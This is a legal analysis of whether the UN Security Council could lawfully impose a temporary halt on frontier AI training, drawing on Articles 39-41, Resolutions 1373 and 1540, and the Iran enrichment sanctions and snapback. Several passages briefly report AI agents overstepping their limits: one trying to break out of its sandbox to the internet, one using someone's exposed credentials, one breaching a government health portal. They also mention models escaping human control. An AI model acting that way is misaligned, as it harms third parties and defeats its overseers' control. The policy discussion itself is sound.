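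Article 39 does not require an aggressor. The Council has treated civil wars as threats to the peace, and the ICTY appeals judges accepted that practice, citing the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. In its Ebola resolution, the Council found such a threat with no one to blame. The lack of an aggressor is therefore a poor legal argument against calling AI training a threat to the peace, though it may be an effective political one, since members find it easier to agree on sanctions when they can name an offender.

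A more serious problem is that experts disagree about how likely it is that a model able to improve its successors would escape human control, and how soon that might happen. An opponent could argue that the Council should not shut down the world's most expensive computing projects based on a forecast.

The Charter sets no standard of proof for a threat to the peace, and its first purpose includes preventing such threats. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 before any terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. But acting on uncertain evidence makes mistakes more likely. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1530, which named the Basque group ETA as the perpetrator. Spanish investigators soon traced the attack to Islamist militants. The error had little legal effect because the resolution imposed no sanctions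 on ETA. An equally hasty finding about an AI model could stop work in dozens of laboratories. The case for making a halt short, with a fixed review date, is therefore stronger when the evidence is less certain.

Opponents could also say that training only adjusts numbers inside a computer, and that any harm comes later, when someone uses the model. This is less true than it used to be, because in one stage of modern training, developers have a model carry out tasks with software tools and adjust its parameters to reward success. The model is therefore already acting during training. OpenAI described several episodes of this kind from May 2026. In one training run, an agent that could not reach the files it needed for its task tried and failed to break through to the internet. In another, an agent searching for a missing file used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials.

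The Australian breach may be another example, but reports differ on whether the agent was in training. TechRadar called the agent's task an internal capability evaluation, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* placed the breach in a training exercise but also used the word "evaluation". If the agent was in training at the time, a training run caused an unauthorised intrusion into another country's government systems, but the case is weak evidence about training if the agent was only being evaluated.

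Even on the first reading, the harm was small by the Council's standards. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England and infected computers in about 150 countries, yet the Council never declared it a threat to the peace. The reply to this objection therefore shows that training can cause harm, but not that it has caused harm on the scale that usually leads the Council to act, so a determination would still have to rest mainly on a forecast.

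The Council could probably lawfully determine that AI training is a threat to the peace, because it has wide discretion and has already made such findings about disease and weapons. The incidents of 2026 would be weak support on their own. A credible trigger finding like the one in the invented example would add evidence of a specific dangerous ability and a reason to act before anyone trained a larger model.

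The Council has done little to prepare for such a decision. In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation concluded that the implications of AI for threat determinations under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". Its examples mostly concern the use of AI in conflict, such as automated targeting, disinformation and cyberattacks. A finding that training threatens the peace would go further, because nobody would yet have used the model. The Center recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It considers this kind of adaptation more realistic than creating a new Council body, because the permanent members lack the consensus to create one. The 1992 statement on weapons proliferation is a useful precedent, since it gave the Council agreed language that members used twelve years later in Resolution 1540.

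### Would Article 40 suit a temporary halt?

Provisional measures look well suited to the period just after a trigger finding, when other experts still need to test the model. A government could comply without admitting that its companies had built anything dangerous, because Article 40 protects its legal position. OpenAI took a comparable step on 25 July, after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it, while its investigation continued.

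Such a modest measure might also be easier to negotiate. Lee, a law professor in Seoul, argues in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency safeguards may be the minimum countries can agree on while broader regulation remains out of reach. However, Lee was writing about a hotline between two governments, which demands far less of them than a halt would.

Article 40 has a serious legal weakness, however. In the Tadić appeal, the ICTY judges compared provisional measures to a "holding operation" and did not regard them as enforcement action. On that view, the Chapter VII exception to the rule on domestic jurisdiction does not apply to them, and a country could argue that the Council had no authority under Article 40 over a data centre on its own soil. The judges also noted great controversy over whether provisional measures bind states at all. A government resisting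 a halt would quote both points, even though the judges made them only in passing, to explain why their tribunal did not fall under Article 40.

That government might still lose the argument about domestic jurisdiction. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that whether a matter is solely domestic depends on the development of international relations. As states take on international commitments about AI, it becomes harder to claim that large training runs concern only the country where they happen. Those commitments are currently few and mostly voluntary.

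The Council's practice offers some support for binding provisional measures. In Resolution 54 (1948), it ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40. It cited Articles 39 and 40 when it demanded an end to the Iran–Iraq war in 1987 and Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait in 1990. In 2006, it used Article 40 to make Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment mandatory. The "parties concerned" were obvious in each case. For a worldwide halt, they might be every state, or only those with large AI laboratories.

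Drafters could avoid most of these problems by keeping the order under Article 41 and borrowing the useful features of Article 40. The resolution in the invented example would then need a threat determination in its preamble:

> *Determining* that training runs of more than 10^26 operations, undertaken before independent experts have assessed the ability described in the technical body's report, constitute a threat to international peace and security,

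This wording treats the training itself as the threat, as Resolution 418 treated the acquisition of arms, so the halt addresses the danger the Council has identified. A separate paragraph could state that complying does not affect any state's rights, claims or position, and another could require the experts to report before the six months end.

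## Can the Council write rules for every state, as in Resolution 1540?

A worldwide training halt would look more like a law than like the sanctions the Council imposes on single countries. A binding resolution is legislative if it sets general rules for all states with no end date. The clearest examples are Resolution 1373 on terrorism and Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 several governments disputed the Council's right to make such rules.

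### Resolution 1373

During the 1990s the Council created war crimes tribunals, marked out the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and put territories under UN administration. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that each of these acts still dealt with a conflict in a particular place. He dates the change to 28 September 2001, when the Council adopted Resolution 1373, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

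The Council decided that all states must make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny them safe haven and guard their borders against them. It did not limit these duties to Al-Qaeda or Afghanistan, and it set no end date. It also created a committee of all Council members and called on states to report to the committee within 90 days.

Several of these rules came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism, which only four states had ratified by then. The Council made them binding on all 189 UN members in a single vote. But it did not define terrorism, because the General Assembly had been arguing over a definition for years and the sponsors wanted the text to pass quickly. Each government could therefore decide for itself whom to treat as a terrorist. A resolution against "dangerous" AI training would have the same weakness if it set no numerical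 threshold or other test for danger.

### How Resolution 1540 came about

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The United States already led the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members co-operate to intercept suspect cargoes. But it was voluntary and open only to invited states, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The weapons treaties had different memberships and were aimed mainly at governments, which left gaps for private smugglers. In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had sold nuclear technology abroad.

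The permanent members negotiated Resolution 1540 among themselves for about five months before showing a draft to the rest of the Council. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the draft changed from a plan to counter proliferation into a narrower code of conduct that all five could accept. China, for example, had the others delete a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect shipments.

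Six countries, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, then asked for an open debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's members signed up to speak. The sponsors revised the draft three times. The record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that all fifteen members voted for it on 28 April 2004.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) has five binding paragraphs, each beginning with "decides". Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

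Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using these weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of these activities.

Under paragraph 3, states must account for the weapons and the materials used to make them, protect them physically, and police their borders against trafficking. They must also control exports and the brokers, shippers and lenders involved, and punish violations of their export laws.

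In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1540, the Council set up a committee of all its members, to last up to two years, and called on states to send it a first report within six months. Paragraph 5 rules out any interpretation that would conflict with the three main weapons treaties or change the responsibilities of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate.

The remaining paragraphs mostly contain recommendations and offers. The Council encouraged states to draw up lists of controlled items, invited them to help countries that lacked lawyers or equipment, and called on them to explain the rules to industry. It also said it would monitor progress and take further decisions if necessary.

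In Resolution 1540, the Council set an expiry date only for the committee, whose mandate it has since extended to November 2032. The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 continue until the Council ends them with a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

The word "appropriate" leaves governments a lot of discretion, and the Stimson Center notes that they disagree about what it means. France defended this approach during the negotiations, saying the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. That works for export controls, where partial improvement still helps. A training halt allows less local variation, because developers could move to the most lenient country.

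### The dispute over Council legislation

The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the record of the open debate on 22 April 2004, contains most of the arguments that lawyers still use. India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, warned that a Council with both legislative and Chapter VII powers could upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly. He also asked "who will monitor the monitors?" if the Council both wrote the rules and checked compliance.

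Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, told the Council that the Charter had not envisaged it writing rules for every state. India would not accept outside rules on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty. That position is hard to reconcile with Article 25, which makes no exception for national constitutions.

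Pakistan, which then had an elected seat, objected that five states with nuclear weapons and vetoes should not oversee other countries' non-proliferation. Its ambassador also argued that the danger from non-state actors might be real but was not imminent, so it was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. Iran's *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* denied that the Charter authorised the Council to act as "a global legislature".

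Other objections were more practical. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. South Africa pointed out that hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics also use some of the materials covered. It added that without a list of controlled items, governments would interpret the rules differently.

The sponsors replied that the danger was urgent. Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore, which was not on the Council but supported the draft, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said it could take years to negotiate. Algeria accepted the Council's action as an exception, although its ambassador said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate.

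Spain, a co-sponsor of Resolution 1540, described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community". Its ambassador concluded that the Council should preferably act by consensus and consult other states first. The United States promised that the resolution would not force anyone to join a treaty, and Britain promised that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Pakistan eventually voted in favour but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

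Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, welcomed lawmaking by the Council as long as it was used prudently, because treaty-making had become too slow for some problems. Eric Rosand, then a US State Department official, defended Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as practical answers to urgent global threats and stressed that the Charter places few express limits on the Council. Matthew Happold argued in a 2003 article that Resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers, because Chapter VII was meant for particular situations and not for general rules of unlimited duration.

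Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, took a position between them. He accepted that the Council can impose general and abstract duties, but only to maintain peace and security and only in proportion to the threat. He also showed that many delegations in 2004, including several critics, agreed that existing law had a gap. Egypt's delegate, for example, wanted any Council rules to last only until states could conclude a treaty.

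The defenders have the better legal argument. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", not only to threats from one country or crisis, and the list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended.

Opponents of such rules have a stronger argument when the rules cover weapons. Article 26 of the Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, "to be submitted to the Members of the United Nations", which suggests that members decide whether to accept them. The Council did order Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but that order applied to a single country, which had invaded Kuwait the year before. Resolution 1540 avoided the problem because it did not restrict governments' own arsenals. A halt that covered military laboratories would have more trouble avoiding it if lawyers came to regard frontier AI models as armaments.

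### What later practice has settled

The Council used the same method in Resolution 2178 (2014), when thousands of foreigners were travelling to join Islamic State. It required all states to criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism. In Resolution 2396 (2017), it told states to collect airline passenger data and biometric records. Hou (2023) also classes the Council's resolutions on migrant smuggling as legislation. The best known of these, Resolution 2240 (2015), fits the description poorly because it allowed states to inspect suspect ships off Libya for one year but did not require it.

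Wang (2025) finds that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, partly because of lessons from Resolution 1540, and thinks that changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand the practice (*“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*). Wang also thinks that the Council is not a legislature and misused its powers in these resolutions, but that states must still obey them.

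Wang also counts Resolution 1422 (2002), which resembles a temporary halt more closely than Resolution 1540 does. The United States wanted to protect its peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council asked the Court to wait twelve months before investigating or prosecuting personnel from non-member states over UN operations, and it intended to renew the request each year. Many governments complained that there was no actual threat to the peace to justify the measure. The Council renewed it in 2003, but the United States withdrew its request for another renewal in 2004 because it lacked the votes. A training halt with an expiry date would also need enough votes each time it came up for renewal.

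Attempts to restrain states' own weapons have done worse. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. A rival Russian draft won only seven votes the next month.

Governments now generally treat Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as binding, though many have been slow to pass all the laws they require. India has reported to the 1540 committee despite its letter. This practice makes it hard to argue that the Council can never set general rules. It is weaker evidence of how far the power extends, because most of these rules concerned terrorists and smugglers whom almost every government already wanted to stop.

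The halt in the invented example would be only partly legislative because it expires, so it would meet Egypt's condition better than Resolution 1540 did. Pakistan's objection about imminence would be harder to answer, because a trigger finding would not show that harm was imminent.

### Would a licensed AI laboratory be a non-state actor?

A footnote to Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers. A private company can therefore fall outside the definition. For example, a contractor that builds nuclear missiles for the US Navy acts under American authority, so the ban in paragraph 2 does not cover its work. In the open debate, the American delegate described non-state actors more briefly as "those not authorized by the State".

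If the Council copied this definition into an AI resolution and a government then licensed a company to train frontier models, the American reading would exempt the company from the ban because it had the state's authorisation. A narrower reading is possible, because a licence usually permits people to pursue their own business and does not make them agents of the state. On that view, a licensed commercial laboratory would still be a non-state actor, but a laboratory working under a defence contract might not be.

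The definition works even less well in a country that requires no licence, because a company there can train a model legally without any official having authorised it. Under the American reading, that company would probably be a non-state actor, so the resolution would ban its training run but allow an identical run by a licensed company in another country. Governments could also exempt their own companies by issuing licences.

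This problem matters less for weapons of mass destruction. Few governments license private companies to make nerve agents for the companies' own purposes, and most have promised in the Chemical Weapons Convention not to permit it. But the Khan case showed that the meaning of "authority" can still matter a great deal. Khan had run a government laboratory, but Pakistan treated his sales network as a private crime. India's ambassador insisted that states could not escape responsibility by blaming private enterprise. Pakistan welcomed the addition of "henceforth" to the preamble, which it read as confirming that the resolution did not apply to past events.

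Because the footnote applies to Resolution 1540 alone, the drafters of an AI resolution could write their own definition:

> *Developer*: any person or body, including any organ of a State, that carries out a training run, whether or not a State has authorised it.

### Proposals to extend Resolution 1540 to AI

Two writers have proposed extending Resolution 1540 to AI. One of them, Punzi (2024), argues in *New technologies and AI* that the Council should widen the resolution to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. She observes that it already covers some AI systems, because it defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That would include an autonomous drone built to spray a nerve agent.

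Resolution 1540 covers some dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that "could be used" to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government listed an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen, paragraph 3 would arguably require it to protect the model's parameters and control their export. Punzi finds a gap here because she reads the resolution as covering only technology made specifically for weapons, but that limit appears only in the definition of delivery systems.

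In January 2025 the US Commerce Department took a step in this direction by adding the parameters of some unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to its export control list. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have controlled who could receive a finished model, but it would not have stopped American companies from training larger ones.

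Punzi also suggests that generative AI might count as a weapon of mass destruction, because people could use it to spread convincing falsehoods and destabilise societies. This argument is weak because disinformation, though it can do serious damage, has little in common with the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that the resolution names, and such a broad category would include a great deal of ordinary software. Her argument about AI as an aid to weapon-making is stronger, although her evidence is out of date. She cites OpenAI's assessment from late 2023 that its models added little to what a search engine could offer. By July 2025, OpenAI was taking extra precautions with one of its products because it could not rule out that the system would help a novice cause severe biological harm.

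Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, focuses more on drones and other weapons that use AI, including those deployed in Libya in 2020. She argues that such weapons fall outside Resolution 1540, and that the Council should either amend it or adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She does not equate AI with weapons of mass destruction. She argues for new rules mainly because armed groups can obtain AI tools far more easily than nuclear material, partly because software costs almost nothing to copy.

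Neither proposal would stop a frontier training run. Punzi's would mainly control uses of AI that help people build or deliver prohibited weapons, and Nicolini's would control the spread of AI-enabled weapons. Paragraph 2 already covers a terrorist who makes a toxin for an attack, whether or not he uses a chatbot. A company that trains a general-purpose model, by contrast, has no particular weapon in mind, and its model may be useful for thousands of harmless tasks.

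If the capability trigger is the ability to help make biological weapons, the Council could build on its existing finding that the spread of such weapons threatens the peace. The trigger in the invented example, AI research without human help, has no direct connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the Council would need a new threat determination and a new resolution.

### What an AI resolution would need

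Drafters could still borrow the structure of Resolution 1540. The table matches its main parts with possible AI provisions, which use the threshold from the invented example.

| Part of Resolution 1540 | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Preamble: the spread of weapons threatens the peace | Training runs above 10^26 operations threaten the peace after a trigger finding |
| Paragraph 1: no support for non-state actors | During a halt, no state carries out, funds or hosts such a run |
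| Paragraph 2: laws against non-state weapons activity | Every state gives an official the legal power to stop any developer, with penalties for refusal |
| Paragraph 3: controls on materials, borders and exports | States register large data centres, require records of the computation used, secure model parameters and control exports of advanced chips |
| Paragraph 4: committee and reports | A committee with technical staff receives reports within weeks |
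| Paragraph 5: existing treaties stay intact | The resolution leaves existing arms treaties intact |
| Paragraph 7: help on request | States with expertise help others to measure training runs |
| Footnote: definitions | Definitions of an operation, a training run and a developer |
| No end date for the main duties | The halt ends after six months unless the Council renews it |

South Africa's complaint about missing lists shows why the definitions matter. Companies might try to stay below the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, so the definition of a training run would have to count all the computation that goes into a single model, including further training of an existing model.

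To adapt Resolution 1540 to an AI training halt, the Council would need to change the timetable most. States had six months just to send their first reports under the resolution, and the United States did not expect all of them to have finished implementing it by then. Chile considered two years a realistic period for passing national laws. A six-month halt could expire before many parliaments had voted on laws to enforce it.

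The Council could avoid this delay by adopting the standing duties in advance. States would then already have passed their laws and registered their data centres, and the Council would order a halt separately if there were a trigger finding. The first resolution would be fully legislative and so would revive the objections raised to Resolution 1540 in 2004, but any later emergency order could be short.

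### Whose work the rules would stop

After the vote on Resolution 1540, Britain's ambassador stressed that its obligations applied "without favour" to permanent members and all other states. The text did apply equally, but it required little change from the permanent members. They had to keep weapons away from private groups, which they already wanted to do, and the ban did not cover their own nuclear forces. Chatham House, the London research institute, expected the resolution to mainly affect non-state actors.

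Many delegations noticed the imbalance and asked for stronger language on disarmament. The sponsors put a reference to disarmament in the preamble, where it created no new duty. The resolution also did not restrict Pakistan's arsenal. Immediately after voting for it, Pakistan's ambassador announced that the country would keep developing nuclear weapons and missiles and would refuse any inspection of them.

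Unlike Resolution 1540, a training halt would place its main burden on two of the Council's permanent members. The United States and China would have to stop their own companies and government laboratories from doing work that both regard as important to their economic and military strength. Most other states have no frontier laboratory and would give up little by complying. Pakistan complained in 2004 that powerful states were writing rules for others, an objection that would be weaker against a halt. The halt might therefore attract some of the countries that resented Resolution 1540 but lose the support of the governments that wrote it.

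The Council's earlier resolutions offer little help with this problem. In Resolution 984 (1995), which Russia cited during the open debate as an example of the Council's authority over international security, the Council only took note of promises the nuclear powers had already made about when they would use their weapons. In Resolution 1172 (1998), the Council called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons after both had tested them. The resolution did not cite Chapter VII, and both countries continued their programmes, though neither held a veto.

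## What happened when the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium?

In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research, because international inspectors could not establish that its nuclear programme was peaceful. Eight years earlier, it had only called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons. The Iran order is the nearest precedent for a training halt because enrichment, like AI, has civilian and military uses, and the Council acted on a technical agency's reports before Iran had built a weapon.

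In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and engineers link many centrifuges together to repeat the step. If they start with 1,000 atoms and lose no uranium-235, they must remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5% uranium-235, a typical level for power station fuel. Removing another 188 brings the uranium to 60%, and removing four more brings it to 90%, the usual level for a bomb. The same centrifuges can do every step, and most of the work is done by the time they have made reactor fuel.

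### From the inspectors to the Council

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970 and agreed to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. But its enrichment work stayed secret until 2002, as Ford recounts in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*. France, Germany and Britain then persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily while they negotiated. According to Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, Iran accepted in November 2003, broke the terms intermittently for a year, then signed a more specific agreement, which it breached in August 2005 by removing IAEA seals from a plant in Esfahan.

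The following month the IAEA's 35-member board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran's past concealment amounted to non-compliance with its inspection agreement. The board did not send the case to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, after Iran had restarted enrichment research at its Natanz site. That vote was 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions. In March the Council's president issued a non-binding statement asking Iran to stop. In April Iran announced that it had made reactor-grade uranium with a group of 164 centrifuges.

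On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1696 under Article 40, which covers provisional measures. It demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, a way of extracting plutonium from used fuel, and gave it until 31 August. The vote was 14 to 1, with Qatar against. Qatar's representative objected to the timing, according to the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006). He said his region was "inflamed", and he wanted to give Iran a few more days to answer an offer from the six countries negotiating with it.

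The order turned the IAEA's request that Iran suspend enrichment into a legal duty. Reed accepts that Iran had been right to call its earlier suspension voluntary, because neither the NPT nor the IAEA's statute let the agency require one. The Council could require it with a single vote, and an AI technical body without enforcement powers could rely on the Council in the same way.

### Four rounds of sanctions

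Iran kept enriching, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737. This time it used the word "decides" and cited Article 41. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reproduces the draft. Iran had to suspend enrichment, "including research and development", and suspend work on a heavy-water reactor, which could have produced plutonium. All states had to block supplies for these activities and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. The Council created a committee of its members to oversee the sanctions, asked the IAEA to report within 60 days, and promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment.

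Britain's ambassador complained that Iran had "simply thumbed its nose at the Security Council". Russia's ambassador stressed that the measures did not permit the use of force, and China's called them limited and reversible.

The Council then tightened the sanctions three times. The table shows each vote and the approximate number of centrifuges Iran had installed by then, based on IAEA reports.

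| Resolution | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main addition | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Demand to suspend | 164 |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on nuclear supplies, asset freezes | 330 |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports | 1,000 |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Travel bans, more listed companies | 3,000 |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Repeats the earlier demands | 4,000 |
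| 1929, June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, expert panel | 8,500 |

Support on the Council fell as the sanctions grew. Brazil and Turkey voted against Resolution 1929 because they had just negotiated a deal for Iran to send some of its uranium abroad. They and Lebanon, which abstained, thought the deal could help diplomacy and saw sanctions as a failure of diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010).

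By November 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than a hundred times as many as when the Council first ordered it to stop, though only about half were enriching uranium. The ban on supplies probably slowed the programme, because Iran needed special steel and carbon fibre from abroad and still relied mostly on an old, inefficient design. Sabotage slowed it too. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, disabled roughly 1,000 centrifuges. Nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran would have built without the sanctions, but it never suspended enrichment while the order was in force.

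### Did Iran have a right to enrich?

Iran told the Council in July 2006 that its programme threatened nobody, so the Council had no legal basis for dealing with it. Iran also relied on Article IV of the NPT, under which nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of its parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article does not mention enrichment, but Iran and many other states read it as covering fuel production.

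Reed answered that Article 25 of the Charter obliged Iran to carry out the Council's order and that Article 103 ranked that duty above the treaty. In a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Why Is the New Agreement Between P5+1 and Iran Not Void?* (2013), Larry Johnson, a former senior UN legal official, similarly described the suspension as a requirement the Council had imposed "over and above" Iran's duties under the NPT.

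The legal scholar Dan Joyner objected that Article 103 gives the Charter priority only over conflicting obligations. In a comment on Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013), he argued that enrichment is a right, so Iran had no competing obligation for the Charter to override. He is probably correct about the wording, but Article 25 would bind Iran to obey the order even if Article 103 did not apply. A state that may enrich uranium is also free not to, so Iran could obey the Council without breaching the treaty.

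Iran therefore had to show that the Council had exceeded its powers. Article IV gives little support for that argument, because it limits how governments may interpret "this Treaty", and the Council issued its order under the Charter. Iran's denial that there was a threat to the peace is more interesting, because neither Resolution 1696 nor Resolution 1737 contains the usual sentence determining that a threat exists. Reed wrote that the Council had made the necessary determination by adopting Resolution 1696, but in both resolutions the Council said only that it was "concerned by the proliferation risks" of the programme and mindful of its responsibility for peace.

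Most lawyers treat the determination as implied, since Articles 40 and 41 depend on one. The softer wording may also have made it easier for Russia and China to vote in favour, because no one could later cite a formal finding as grounds for war. Negotiators on a training halt could copy this wording to win votes, but opponents could then use the same argument Iran did.

Iran had a better legal objection than an AI power would have, because no widely ratified treaty gives states an inalienable right to train AI models.

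### The 2015 deal

The measures that hurt Iran most came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States penalised foreign banks that handled payments for it. Both said their measures built on Resolution 1929, whose preamble mentioned a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work. The following year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted.

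In November 2013 Iran and the six negotiating powers reached an interim deal. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5% and to stop installing centrifuges, in return for limited sanctions relief. All five permanent members of the Council signed the deal, which let Iran keep enriching at lower levels even though the Council's order to stop was still in force. The title of an Opinio Juris article asked why the agreement was not void. One answer is that the deal allowed Iran to enrich but did not oblige it to, so nobody had agreed to breach the Charter. Iran kept to the deal but remained in breach of the Council's order for two more years.

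The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, capped the centrifuges enriching uranium at 5,060 for ten years. For fifteen years it limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kilograms. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 on 20 July. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required, and the six earlier resolutions lapsed, including the order to suspend enrichment. The Council had accepted about thirty times as many working centrifuges as Iran had when the Council first demanded that it stop enriching altogether.

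The order was still useful in bargaining, because Iran wanted the Council to remove it and accepted limits and inspections in exchange. The IAEA found that Iran kept within the main limits for more than three years. Iran therefore complied better with terms it had negotiated than with the order. Oil sanctions and a new president also pushed Iran towards a deal, so the Council's resolutions were only part of the reason for it.

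### How snapback works

The Western governments would give up their sanctions only if they could restore them without Russian or Chinese permission. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 set out the procedure, which became known as snapback:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It does not have to prove the breach to anyone.
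2. Any Council member may propose a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive decision.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days end, the old resolutions apply again from midnight, Greenwich Mean Time.

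The state that wanted sanctions back could veto the draft, so its opponents could not stop the process. If nobody used this reverse veto by 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 would expire, ending the procedure. Under paragraph 14, returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the work complied with the deal and the resolutions.

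### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Two years later his government tried to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire under Resolution 2231. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States for the draft resolution on 14 August 2020. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the Council a snapback notification.

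Pompeo argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that nothing in the text took that status away from a country that left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected the notification. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, declined to act on it because the members disagreed, and Niger did the same in September. No vote took place. The United States announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

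Nobody could veto a snapback, but the Council's members could still refuse to recognise that one had begun. Pompeo's literal reading of the resolution was defensible, but it failed because the other governments found it absurd for a country to enforce a deal it had abandoned. An AI order that let certain states trigger a halt would need to specify whether a state loses that power when it breaks the rules itself.

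### The European notification of 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and started enriching to 60% in 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June.

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to extend that deadline if Iran would resume talks with the United States, meet its inspection obligations and address its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 9 September, during the 30-day period, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for inspections, but the Europeans thought this was not enough.

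On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without any vetoes. But Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions if the Europeans had needed to propose them in the usual way.

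A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months to allow more diplomacy. The Council rejected this by the same margin. France's ambassador said Iran had still not revealed where it was keeping 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions and the order to suspend all enrichment returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already the 28th in Europe.

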